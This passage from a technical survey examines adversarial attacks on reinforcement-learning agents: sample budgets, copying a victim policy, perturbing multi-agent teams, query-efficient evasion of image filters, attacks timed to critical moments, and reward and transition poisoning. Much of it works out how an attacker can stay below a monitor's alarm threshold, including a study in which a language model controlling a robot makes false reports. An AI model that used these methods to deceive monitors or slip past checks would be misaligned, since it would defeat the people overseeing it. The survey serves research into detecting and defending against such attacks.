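|---|---|---|
| On-policy | PPO | 60 million, or 100 million for a few tasks, in *MuJoCo Playground*; 4 million in *FlashSAC* |
| Off-policy | SAC | 5 million in *MuJoCo Playground* |
| Off-policy | SimbaV2 | 1 million |
| Model-based | TD-MPC2 | 1 million |
| Model-based | EfficientTDMPC | 200,000 for easy tasks, 1 million for hard ones |

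Because researchers chose these budgets in advance, the numbers give only a rough idea of how many steps each algorithm needs. Evers and colleagues compared two model-based algorithms more directly. Their algorithm reached the final performance of its predecessor, BMPC, in 57% fewer steps, averaged over this suite and a set of humanoid tasks. On a task with a budget of one million steps, that would be about 430,000 steps.

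*Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports the number of steps needed to reach a target return on four other simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, SAC needed 115,000 steps and PPO needed 950,000. On Walker2d, SAC needed 905,000 and PPO needed 980,000. If switching from PPO to SAC saved an attacker the same proportion of steps, an attack that took 20 million steps with PPO would take about 2.4 million at the HalfCheetah ratio and 18 million at the Walker2d ratio.

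Model-based algorithms no longer clearly outperform the best off-policy ones. After one million steps on a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the model-based algorithms TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 scored 584 and 230, while the off-policy algorithms MR.Q and SimbaV2 scored 567 and 436. The choice of algorithm within a family can therefore matter more than whether the algorithm is model-based or off-policy.

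None of these tasks includes a victim. An attacker's rewards may be rarer, and a victim's reactions may be harder to predict than a simulated body's movements. The benchmark shows that many attackers could probably learn from fewer steps than they have used, but we can't reliably estimate how many fewer from it.

### What attackers have spent

Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. However, they trained five attackers with different random seeds against each victim and reported the best one, so the attack took 100 million steps per victim in total, or between 7% and 15% of the victim's training.

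Even this figure leaves out the steps used to tune the learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings and also tuned some by hand. If each random trial had run for 20 million steps, the random search would have taken two billion steps, more than the victims' training. An attacker who copies the published settings avoids most of these steps. The extra training didn't guarantee success. In a sumo game, the attackers beat one victim 88% of the time but another only 45% of the time, less often than an ordinary opponent did.

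Peng and colleagues report that, with two neutral agents on the StarCraft map "8m," training took 2 million episodes with their estimated reward and 18 million with a conventional one. An episode contains many steps, so by these figures the attack would need far more interactions than that of Gleave and colleagues. The unit may be a mistake, because StarCraft victims in other work trained for only about 20 million steps in total.

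Attackers who don't learn by trial and error need the fewest interactions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) uses a recording of 1,000 to 5,000 steps to build attacks on teams of agents. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single recorded episode, but also a copy of the victim's network.

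| Attack | Victim | Access | Method | Learning interactions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Humanoid runner | Plays against the victim | PPO | 20 million steps per run | Wins 86% of games |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Four control tasks | Alters observations, knows the environment's rules | Reinforcement learning with a penalty on evidence | 4 million steps | Cart-pole score falls from 500 to 11 |
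| Peng and colleagues | StarCraft team | Adds neutral agents | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 million episodes, as reported | Win rate falls by 80% to 87% |
| Andam and colleagues, imitation | Cooperating teams | Reads observations and actions, alters observations | Copy of the policy | 5,000 steps | Varies widely by task |
| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | Cooperating teams | Reads and alters observations | Network that predicts observations | 5,000 steps, though 1,000 can be enough | Often matches imitation |
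| Andam and colleagues, Hadamard | Cooperating teams | Alters observations without reading them | Precomputed patterns | None | Beats random noise in many tasks |
| Tekgul and colleagues | Atari players | Full copy of the victim's network | One pattern added to every image | One episode | Score falls by up to 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | DreamerV3 | Full access to the victim's network | Search over 32 numbers per image | One clean recording | Walking score falls from 952 to 704 |

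The counts don't include steps under attack after the learning is finished, and they come from attackers with very different access. Tekgul and colleagues needed little data because they could use the victim's network, which had already been trained for millions of steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker started with the environment's rules. Neither count would be enough for an attacker who had to discover this information first.

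### Twenty million steps in hours

Tekgul and colleagues give 60 images per second as the rate at which their Atari players receive observations. At that rate, an attacker would need

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 3{,}600} \approx 93 \text{ hours}$$

to complete 20 million steps against one running victim, or almost four days without a break. Five training runs would take 19 days. Many systems act much more slowly. With one decision per second, a single run would take 231 days, and with one order per day, as in the warehouse, about 55,000 years.

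The attack takes four days, but a monitor can react in seconds. In the earlier Gaussian example, a monitor needed 1,500 steps to detect a shift of 0.1, which is 25 seconds at 60 steps per second. To keep the total evidence over 20 million steps below 0.1 nats, the attacker would have to limit any constant shift to 0.0001 standard deviations, and it would be almost impossible to learn anything from such small changes.

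In a private simulator, none of these steps is exposed. The attacker can also run many copies at once. With 2,048 copies, each running at the speed of the real system, 20 million steps would take less than three minutes if the computer could sustain that speed. The attacker can also restart the simulator at any time. As Tekgul and colleagues note, some attacks test several altered versions of the same observation and reset the environment in between, which is impossible with a robot that is already moving.

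The best choice of algorithm therefore depends on where the attacker trains. In a fast simulator, PPO's need for more data hardly matters. An attacker training against a running victim would prefer a model-based algorithm, even though it needs more computing for each step. Evers and colleagues' algorithm takes about 47 minutes to train on 100,000 steps, or 35 steps per second, on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, learning from one million steps would take almost eight hours, while collecting them at 60 per second would take 4.6 hours.

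### Training in an inaccurate simulator

A simulator helps only if the attack still works on the real system. Engineers who train robots in simulation face the same problem. They often use domain randomization, varying the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with all of them.

Hamed and colleagues tested this by training policies under four ranges of variation and then changing the physics. In the narrowest range, the mass of each body part varied by up to 15%, and in the widest it varied from half to 1.8 times its normal value. Randomization helped PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on some tasks but gave none of them a consistent advantage. Wider ranges didn't reliably give better results, even when they covered the test conditions and the narrow range did not.

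An attacker who is unsure about the real system therefore can't just train on every possibility. The attacker has to find out roughly what the system is like, perhaps from a recording, and choose a suitable range of possibilities to train on. Hamed and colleagues tested ordinary control policies, moved them only between simulators, and reported transfer results for the best of their training runs. An attack may transfer less well than those policies because it often relies on a precise weakness of the victim.

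The attacker also needs a victim to put in the simulator. It could train a substitute on the same task, hoping the two networks share weaknesses, but the attack is then usually less effective on the real victim. Alternatively, it could copy the victim by imitating its behavior.

### Copying the victim from recordings

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) investigated whether an attacker could copy a policy from a limited number of passive observations and then use the copy to prepare an attack. The method starts from recordings of the victim's observations and actions, then improves the copy through reinforcement learning. The attacker needs the victim only for the recordings and can do the further training in their own environment.

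A copy can perform as well as the original while behaving differently. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes experiments on a cart-pole balancing task in which the attacker imitated the victim's behavior. When the copy used the same kind of learning algorithm as the victim, it could reach the same reward, though in one case only on the second attempt. In another case, where the algorithms differed, the copy never reached that reward. Even policies trained with the same kind of algorithm could act quite differently in the same environment.

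For an attacker, the differences between the copy and the victim matter more than the reward. A recording mostly shows states that the victim visits in normal operation, so the copy will be most accurate there. An attack pushes the victim into unusual states, where the copy had few training examples and may react differently. An adversarial policy that beats the copy may therefore fail against the victim, and the attacker will find out only when the attack is exposed.

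The attacker could fill the gaps by sending the victim made-up observations and recording its answers. This needs no environment, but it exposes the interactions the attacker learns from. Many of the queries will look strange to a monitor if the attacker doesn't know which observations are normal, and an attacker that sends only normal ones learns little about unusual states.

### Attacking from 1,000 recorded steps

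Andam and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do without a copy. The victims are teams of agents that have to work together, for example to collect food, move warehouse shelves or fight a StarCraft battle. The attacker can read and alter every agent's observations but cannot see their actions or rewards.

Agents in the same team often see related things, so the attacker can train a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. During the attack, called Misalign, it looks for small changes $\delta$ that make these predictions as wrong as possible:

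$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl\| f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i) \bigr\|^2$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation of agent $i$, and $o_{-i}$ contains the observations of all the other agents. The attacker can change each number in these observations by at most a fixed limit. If two agents have to catch the same target, the altered observations might show it to them in different places. The attacker does not need to know what the agents will do with this information, so it does not have to learn their policies.

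The default recording was 5,000 steps, but 1,000 were often sufficient, and recordings of up to 100,000 steps didn't consistently improve the attack. By comparison, some victims trained for about 5 million steps on the food-gathering game and 20 million in StarCraft. On several StarCraft maps, Misalign did more damage than an imitation-based attack, even though that attack also used 5,000 recorded steps and could see the actions. On two maps, Misalign did almost as much damage as an attacker with full access to the victims' policies.

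Each of the 1,000 steps includes an observation from every agent, so in the largest StarCraft battle, with 27 agents and 285 numbers per observation, they would yield about 7.7 million numbers. The 1,000 steps exclude the attack itself, in which the attacker keeps altering the observations. The number of these exposed interactions depends on how long the attack lasts.

Andam and colleagues argue that collecting less data makes the attack stealthier. It does shorten the time the attacker needs access, but passive listening leaves no evidence in the victims' data however long it lasts. They leave detectability to future work. The attack deliberately makes the agents' observations contradict each other, so a defender could train the same kind of network on clean observations and raise an alarm when its prediction error rises. Misalign would be especially easy to detect this way, since it maximizes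 almost exactly the quantity the defender measures.

The second attack, Hadamard, doesn't need a recording. The attacker adds a different pattern of positive and negative shifts to each agent's observation, with the patterns perpendicular to each other. For example, if two agents see a target's position as two coordinates, the attacker could shift both coordinates up for one agent, and one up and one down for the other. The agents then chase the target in different directions.

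This simple method often did about as much damage as imitation in the food-gathering and shelf-moving tasks, and more than Misalign when the agents could see only their immediate surroundings. On three StarCraft maps it was hardly better than random noise. The method requires no learning interactions, but if the attacker repeats the same pattern at every step, the shift is constant, which is the easiest kind for a monitor to detect.

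The score may also understate the damage. In one food-gathering task, Misalign almost quadrupled the time the team took. In a real warehouse, such a delay could be costly even if the robots finished the job.

### When the victim's network replaces the data

Access to the victim's network can replace almost all the interactions an attacker would otherwise need. In Tekgul and colleagues' attack, the attacker records one episode, copies the network that estimates the value of actions, and calculates a single pattern that changes the victim's decisions in as many of the recorded states as possible. The attacker can then add this pattern to every later image. The calculation is done offline, without querying the victim.

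The pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds to apply, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an earlier attack, and the images arrive 16.7 milliseconds apart. In three Atari games, it could wipe out the victims' entire score even when no pixel changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. The attack needs little data but requires stealing the network, which may be harder to do unnoticed than recording a few thousand steps.

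### Putting a price on suspicious interactions

Counting interactions treats a harmless observation and a reckless probe as equally costly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a better measure for attacks on image filters. Their attacker wants to get a forbidden image past a filter and can test altered versions of it. Each test costs little if the filter accepts the image, but a rejected image may lead the operator to suspend the attacker's account. The total cost is

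$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter rejects, $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a rejection.

Existing attacks did badly by this measure because their designers had tried to minimize only the total number of queries. On a standard image-recognition task, the researchers counted a query as flagged if the model returned the image's original label, and at least half of all queries were flagged. An attack named RayS needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged.

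Many of these queries are part of a search for the boundary between accepted and rejected images. The fastest method is binary search, which tests the midpoint and then repeats with the half that contains the boundary. With 1,000 possible positions, binary search takes ten queries, about half of which are rejected on average. An attacker who starts on the safe side and moves forward one position at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last one is rejected. An attacker who can tolerate two rejections needs at most 45 queries, by taking large steps first and small ones later.

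Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the attack. For RayS, flagged queries fell by at least half, while accepted queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Even at the worst end of both ranges, the 328 queries would rise to about 400, but 116 would be flagged instead of 244. Almost any attacker who wants to avoid suspicion would accept the extra queries.

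For another attack, HopSkipJump, flagged queries fell by less than half while accepted ones increased 350 to 1,400 times. That trade makes sense only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an accepted one. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to check which side of the boundary a single point is on, and the attacker can't avoid landing on the wrong side about half the time.

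The attack with the fewest queries can therefore be the wrong choice for an attacker who wants to avoid rejections. The older OPT attack needs more than five times as many queries as HopSkipJump, but it uses 98% of them to measure distances to the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues made these searches much stealthier, and their version of OPT triggered fewer rejections than HopSkipJump.

These experiments concern image classifiers, but the same approach would suit an attacker of a reinforcement-learning policy. Suppose a robot stops whenever a sensor reading exceeds an unknown limit, and the attacker wants to find the highest reading that won't stop it. Slowly raising a false reading would cause one emergency stop, while binary search would cause several. The slow method is less sample-efficient by the usual measure, but it gives the operator less reason to investigate.

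An image filter judges each query separately, while a sequential monitor adds up small amounts of evidence, so a probe can make later detection more likely without triggering anything at the time. The slow search might therefore be a mistake if every false reading differs noticeably from what the monitor expects. A better measure of each exposed interaction is the average evidence it gives away, in nats. Russo and Proutiere's penalty on the log-likelihood ratio already penalizes an attacker in this way. But an attacker who learns on the running system also leaves evidence with every action it tries and later rejects, and the information rate of its finished policy does not include that evidence.

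## Attacking at a few chosen moments

An attacker can also try to stay hidden by acting less often. In the video game Pong, a wrong move costs the victim almost nothing while the ball is on the far side of the screen, but it can cost a point when the ball is about to reach the victim's paddle. If the attacker makes the victim take action $a$ in state $s$ and then leaves it alone, the expected loss is

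$$V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The best moment for a single attack is when this loss is largest. Attackers rarely know these values exactly, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

### Ranking moments by value or preference

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked a Pong player only in frames where its own estimate of $V(s)$ was above 1.4 (about 120 frames per game). This estimate is high when the player is close to scoring. The attack did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame (about 125 frames per game).

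A state's value can be high even when the next action doesn't matter. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the victim will score whatever it does, so the value is high but the attacker has nothing to gain.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how strongly the victim prefers its favorite action to its least favorite:

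$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

When $c$ reaches a threshold, the attacker alters the image so that the victim takes its lowest-ranked action. If the victim has learned Q-values instead of action probabilities, the attacker first converts them into probabilities. For two actions whose Q-values differ by $\Delta$, $c = \tanh(\Delta/2)$, so a difference of 0.1 gives $c \approx 0.05$ and a difference of 2 gives $c \approx 0.76$. In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps lowered the victim's score as much as attacking every step.

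The measure is less reliable for victims that output probabilities directly, because it then reflects the victim's confidence in an action rather than how much reward it would lose by choosing another. A well-trained policy may choose the better of two actions almost every time, even when the other is only slightly worse. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. An attacker using the preference rule tended to strike on straight road, where the driver had strong preferences but wrong steering did little harm. The car was much easier to crash near a corner.

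### Predicting the damage

Neither rule predicts what will happen after the attack. Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that does, to lure the victim into a chosen state. The attacker trains a network to predict future video frames, samples 2,000 action sequences and narrows the search to those that end closest to the target. It then alters the image to make the victim take the first planned action, and plans again at the next step. With targets up to 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, random enemies made the future harder to predict. This method attacks at every step rather than at a few chosen ones.

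The "critical point attack" in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks* uses prediction to choose the moment. At each step, the attacker predicts the state $M$ steps ahead if it does nothing. It then makes the same prediction for every sequence of $N$ wrong actions it could induce, assuming that the victim behaves normally afterward. A function $T$ measures how dangerous a state is, and the attacker acts if some sequence changes the danger by more than a threshold:

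$$|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta$$

In TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the center of the road. The attacker compared 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. Its predictions of when an attack would cause a crash were right 81.5% of the time, and a single wrong steering command at a well-chosen moment usually made the car crash or lose control. In Pong and Breakout, where $T$ depended mainly on the distance between the ball and the paddle, attacking two steps was enough to make the victim miss.

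The attacker has to understand the task well enough to define $T$. The researchers tried using the victim's reward instead, but reward predictions became inaccurate further into the future. The threshold also needs tuning, because a low one triggers attacks that do little damage and a high one may never trigger any.

### Learning when to attack

In the paper's second method, the "antagonist attack," the attacker trains its own policy instead of relying on a danger function. This policy receives the current state and outputs a number $p$ and an action for the victim. If $p$ is above 0.5 and the attacker has made fewer than $N$ attacks in the episode, the attacker alters the victim's observation to induce that action. The policy's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns to use its few attacks when they do the most damage.

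The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to defeat the victim or greatly reduce its reward. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Task | Preference rule | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | 80 | 1 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

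The paper's abstract gives "fewer than 5 steps" for the last four tasks, which are simulated in MuJoCo, but HalfCheetah took five. The paper also contrasts its results with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, although that figure is an average over five Atari games. In the direct comparison, the preference rule needed 80 steps in TORCS, or 20% of an episode, but only five or six in the Atari games. The new methods therefore improved on it greatly in TORCS but only modestly in Pong and Breakout.

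The Atari counts seem to refer to a single life or rally. Six steps were 9% of the total in Pong, which implies about 67 steps in total, far fewer than in a whole game. A player loses at Pong after losing 21 rallies, so an attacker who needs two steps per rally would attack 42 times in a game, still well below the 120 attacks per game in Kos and Song.

### The data behind a one-step attack

These counts exclude the attacker's preparation. The prediction model for the critical point attack was trained on about 20 million frames and tested on 5 million, all recorded while the victim was learning. An outsider would rarely have such a recording. The attacker also needs the victim's policy, both to predict its reactions and to calculate the image change that will induce the chosen action.

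For the antagonist attack, the researchers trained each MuJoCo attacker for 8 million steps, with a separate version for each limit from one to five attacks. If every version took 8 million steps, finding the smallest number of attacks that was enough took 40 million steps per task.

Some of these learning interactions are themselves attacks. HalfCheetah episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so 8 million steps are 8,000 episodes. An attacker who trained against the deployed victim, using at most five false observations per episode, could show it up to 40,000 of them while learning to attack only five times in an episode.

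### Coordinating changes across every step

Not all more recent attacks try to limit the number of steps they alter. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), called AAT, alters every observation but makes each change depend on earlier ones. It uses a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, to combine information from the past 5, 10 and 20 steps. A second network estimates how much damage is possible in the current state, and the transformer generates a change that should cause that much damage.

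The table compares AAT with three older attacks on victims trained by four algorithms. Each range gives the lowest and highest of the four average scores, each taken over ten runs. The lowest possible score in Pong is −21.

| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 to 427 | 356 to 427 | 20 to 21 | 20 to 21 |
| Standard gradient attack, every step | 34 to 41 | 118 to 130 | −20 | 18 to 20 |
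| Value rule | 31 to 39 | 88 to 95 | −19 to −15 | 18 to 20 |
| Preference rule | 44 to 58 | 68 to 70 | −18 to −11 | 18 to 20 |
| AAT | 6 to 8 | 20 to 28 | −21 to −20 | −19 to −16 |

AAT clearly did more damage than the attacks that choose their moments, which hardly affected the victim in black-box Pong. The standard attack also failed there despite altering every step, so timing doesn't explain the failure. All of these attackers prepared their changes on substitute policies, and the older attacks' changes mostly didn't fool the real victim.

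The gain over other learned attacks is smaller, about 3% by the paper's estimate. One of those attacks lowered a DQN victim's Breakout score to 6.4, compared with 6.6 for AAT.

In a football simulator, AAT often made players pass to the opposing team, while the older attacks mostly made them lose control of the ball. A bad pass helps the opponents score, so the attack's effect continues after the wrong action.

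AAT also needs a lot of data. It learned from 40,000 recorded episodes in which older attacks or random noise had disturbed a policy. At 1,000 steps per episode, that would be 40 million steps under attack. The quality of the recordings matters as well. When AAT trained on 20,000 episodes of successful attacks, it lowered a DQN victim's score in the game Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. When it trained on 20,000 randomly disturbed episodes, the score fell only to 2,326.

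### Whether fewer attacked steps leave less evidence

Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who alters every observation is more likely to be detected. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks* makes the same argument, but neither paper tested a detector.

The tests of AAT offer some indirect evidence that attacking less often could cause fewer alarms, even though each altered state is easier to detect. One detector flagged 69% of the Pong states altered by the preference rule and 45% of those altered by AAT. If the preference rule attacks a quarter of all steps, the detector would flag about 17 states per 100 steps, compared with 45 for AAT. But this comparison doesn't hold the damage fixed, and the detector judges each state separately.

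The Gaussian example from earlier allows a fairer comparison. A steady shift of 0.1 gives the monitor 0.005 nats per step. Suppose the attacker instead shifts the reading by 1 at a random 10% of steps, which gives the same average shift. Let $p$ be the fraction of attacked steps, $f_0$ the normal distribution of the readings and $g$ their distribution when the attacker acts. The monitor doesn't know which steps are under attack, so it sees a mixture:

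$$f_1 = (1-p)f_0 + p\,g = f_0\,(1 + p\,u), \qquad u = \frac{g}{f_0} - 1$$

In normal operation, $u$ averages zero. The KL divergence is the average of $(1+pu)\ln(1+pu)$ over normal data, and for small $pu$ this function is approximately $pu + p^2u^2/2$. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

$$D(f_1\|f_0) \approx \frac{p^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{f_0}[u^2] = \frac{p^2}{2}\,\chi^2(g\|f_0)$$

The average of $u^2$ is called the chi-squared divergence. For a Gaussian shift of size $a$ it equals $e^{a^2}-1$, or 1.72 when $a = 1$. The evidence is therefore about $0.01 \times 1.72/2 = 0.0086$ nats per step. Numerical integration gives a more accurate value of 0.0073, which is still almost 50% more than the steady shift produces. At one false alarm per million steps, the simple delay formula gives a detection time of about 1,900 steps for the occasional large shifts and 2,760 for the steady shift.

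Concentrating the attack makes it easier to detect because large shifts produce readings that are very rare in normal operation. For the same average shift, the formula has $e^{a^2}-1$ in place of $a^2$, so the evidence grows quickly with $a$, and the two expressions are close only when $a$ is small. Shifts of 0.2 at half of the steps leave 0.0051 nats of evidence per step, hardly more than the steady shift. Shifts of 2 at 5% of steps leave about 0.02 nats, four times as much. The square-root rule still applies to random shifts of size 1, but over a long attack they add up to 24% less than a steady shift that leaves the same total evidence.

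This calculation also assumes that the monitor can't predict when the attacker will act. That assumption is doubtful, because a defender with access to the victim's network can calculate its value estimate and preferences at every step, and so can apply the same rules for choosing moments. If the attacker always acts at the highest-ranked 10% of moments, the monitor can concentrate on those. Each one then gives it 0.5 nats, which averages 0.05 nats per step, ten times as much as the steady shift.

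In video games, a monitor may be able to detect an attack without statistics, by comparing consecutive inputs. The Atari victims receive the last four images at every step, so three of the four should also have appeared in the previous input. If the attacker alters all four images at one step and none at the next, the three shared images won't match.

### When occasional large changes are better

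The comparison above assumes that harm is proportional to the total shift, which isn't true of many policies. Suppose the victim takes the wrong action only when the shift is 1 or more. A steady shift of 0.1 then does no harm. A steady shift of 1 causes a wrong action at every step and gives a detector 0.5 nats of evidence each time, while the same shift at a random 10% of steps gives it only about 0.073 nats per wrong action. An attacker who needs a certain number of wrong actions and can wait for them should therefore attack rarely.

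A policy that chooses among a few separate actions has thresholds like this one. Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 on the brightness scale hardly affected their Pong player, but noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered its score. The threshold depends on the direction of the change, since a calculated change of 0.001 in every frame also defeated the player.

An attacker also has reason to make one large change when the victim can't undo the damage. Suppose that a single shift of 3 standard deviations makes a car leave the road. Thirty shifts of 0.1 would add up to the same total and give the monitor only 0.15 nats of evidence, but the driver would correct each small error before the next. The single large shift gives the monitor 4.5 nats on average. If the monitor's sum starts at zero and its alarm threshold is 13.8 nats, that reading would trigger the alarm only about once in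 a thousand times. Even then, the alarm might come too late, since each step in the MuJoCo tasks takes about 4 milliseconds and five attacked steps last only 20.

In other cases, the monitor gives large deviations too little weight. Long-run averages dilute them, so intermittent man-in-the-middle attacks can escape notice. A monitor that only counts alarms treats a very large deviation the same as one just above the threshold.

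### False reports in a team of robots

In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas (2026) analyzed this weakness in a team of robots that measure every cell of a grid and combine the results into a map. The attacker controls one robot and can make it report false values. The others can check a cell by measuring it again, but each check uses a measurement they could have made on a new cell. If two readings of a cell differ by more than a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the team drops the cell from the map. A second test adds up smaller disagreements with each neighbor.

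Anand and Pappas define stealth by the expected number of extra alarms, which must stay below a limit $\epsilon$. A false report therefore adds at most about one alarm on the first test, however wrong it is, and only if a neighbor checks it. The damage, however, keeps growing with the size of the error. A medium-sized error is a poor choice for the attacker because it is likely to cause an alarm but does less damage than a large one.

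They proved an upper limit on the total error any stealthy attacker can add to the map. The limit is the solution of a linear program, and its form depends on the probability $q$ that a neighbor checks a report. With their settings, the worst attack consists of rare reports with the largest possible error when $q$ is below about 0.89, and of many small errors hidden in the measurement noise when $q$ is higher.

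For rare, large errors, the limit on the damage per extra alarm is approximately

$$\frac{V}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible error and $\beta$ is the false-alarm rate of a single check. The second factor is the average number of false reports that escape checking for each one that a neighbor checks. With $V$ at 25 times the standard deviation of the noise and $\beta$ at 5%, an extra alarm buys the attacker about 45 standard deviations of total error if neighbors check 37% of reports. If they check 70%, it buys about 11. Reports that nobody will check cost the attacker no alarms at all. The proof assumes that no more than one other robot measures each cell and that the decision to check doesn't depend on the reported value.

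In simulations with four robots and 36 cells, Anand and Pappas tested an attack based on this analysis. They raised the alarm limit from 0.25 to 2 and ran ten episodes at each setting. The total added error (a single measurement ranges from 0 to 100) rose from 63 to 278 against robots that followed fixed rules and checked about 37% of the false robot's reports. It rose from 20 to 99 against robots controlled by a language model, which checked about 60% to 70%.

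The attack exceeded its alarm limit against the second team, partly because two neighbors sometimes checked the same false report. When Anand and Pappas recalculated the theoretical limit on damage from the alarms the attack actually caused, the damage stayed below it at three of the four settings. At the fourth, the damage was 59 and the limit was 55, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty.

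They also let a language model control the false robot and gave it the alarm limit. Like the planned attack, it mostly reported extreme values, but nearly all its reports were false, and it caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per episode regardless of the limit. The planned attack did roughly as much damage with at most 1.4 extra alarms. Large errors are therefore stealthy only if the attacker also limits how often it makes them.

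This result would change if the monitor accounted for the size of each disagreement. A report that is wrong by 25 standard deviations provides about 156 nats of evidence in a single check, far more than any reasonable threshold. But such a monitor would also flag an honest robot after one serious sensor fault, which is a reason to limit how much a single reading can count.

Checking more reports also reduces the damage, but the robots controlled by a language model checked them unpredictably. With the same instructions, they made between 1 and 13 checks per episode. They were also about as likely to check extreme false reports (68%) as honest ones (62%). Anand and Pappas therefore suggest setting a deadline for new reports and requiring each robot to save some of its measurements for checks after that deadline.

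## Corrupting a policy's training without being noticed

An attack that corrupts a policy's training is called poisoning. The victim keeps its bad policy after the attack ends, whereas an attack on a finished policy does harm only while it continues. The attacker can falsify the rewards so that a bad action looks good, or alter the transitions so that a good action leads to a worse state.

Most papers on poisoning call an attack stealthy if its budget is small. The budget can be the number of corrupted steps, the largest change at any single step, or the total change over all $T$ training steps. An attack can be small by one measure and large by another.

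### The smallest reward change that works

Suppose the warehouse controller also chooses between two suppliers each morning. Supplier A brings an average daily profit of 10 and supplier B brings 8, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the choice doesn't affect later days. An attacker who wants the controller to choose B can falsify the profit figures it learns from. To make B look clearly better, the attacker aims for B's average reported profit to exceed A's by 0.5.

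The attacker has to shift the two averages by 2.5 relative to each other. It can subtract 2.5 from every profit made with A, or subtract 1.25 from each of A's profits and add 1.25 to each of B's. The second attack has the smallest maximum change that would work.

Splitting the change means the attacker must corrupt every step throughout training, although it looks stealthier. If the controller chooses A in 100 of its first 10,000 decisions, the split changes total 12,500. If the attacker lowers only A's profits, the changes total 250 and the other 9,900 steps are untouched. For this reason, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lowers the other actions' rewards rather than raising the target's. A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, like the choice of supplier.

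*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the calculation to several states. The attacker knows the true rewards and transitions and wants the victim to learn a target policy. The target policy's long-run average reward $\rho$ must end up at least $\epsilon$ above that of every other deterministic policy. With 100 states and two actions, there are about $10^{30}$ other policies, but the attacker has to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state. If the target policy beats each of these by at least $\epsilon$, it beats all the others by at least $\epsilon$ too.

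If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, the best attack subtracts the following amount from the reward for each other action $a$ in state $s$, or nothing if the amount is negative:

$$\chi(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho_{\text{target}} + \epsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}$$

Here $\rho_{s,a}$ is the average reward of the neighbor that takes $a$ in $s$, and $\mu_{s,a}$ is the share of time this neighbor spends in $s$. In the supplier example, $\mu$ is 1 and $\chi$ is 10 − 8 + 0.5 = 2.5. If a neighbor's average reward is only 0.2 higher than the target's but the neighbor spends a tenth of its time in $s$, a margin of 0.05 also requires a change of 2.5. The change has to be larger in a rarely visited state because it has less effect on the average there.

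An attacker who can change any reward can succeed with smaller changes. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the largest change in the best such attack is between $\frac{\alpha}{2}\max\chi$ and $\max\chi$. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. In the supplier example, $\alpha$ is 1, so the lower bound is 1.25, which the split attack reaches. The theorem assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state.

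Poisoning transitions is harder than poisoning rewards. If every action in every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. When the attack is possible, the attacker can make the non-target actions lead more often to the state with the lowest value, such as an empty warehouse. In a simulated chain of four states, reward poisoning always worked, but transition poisoning became impossible for margins above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same work, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together. In its experiments, this combined attack needed smaller changes.

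### Why a fast learner is easier to steer

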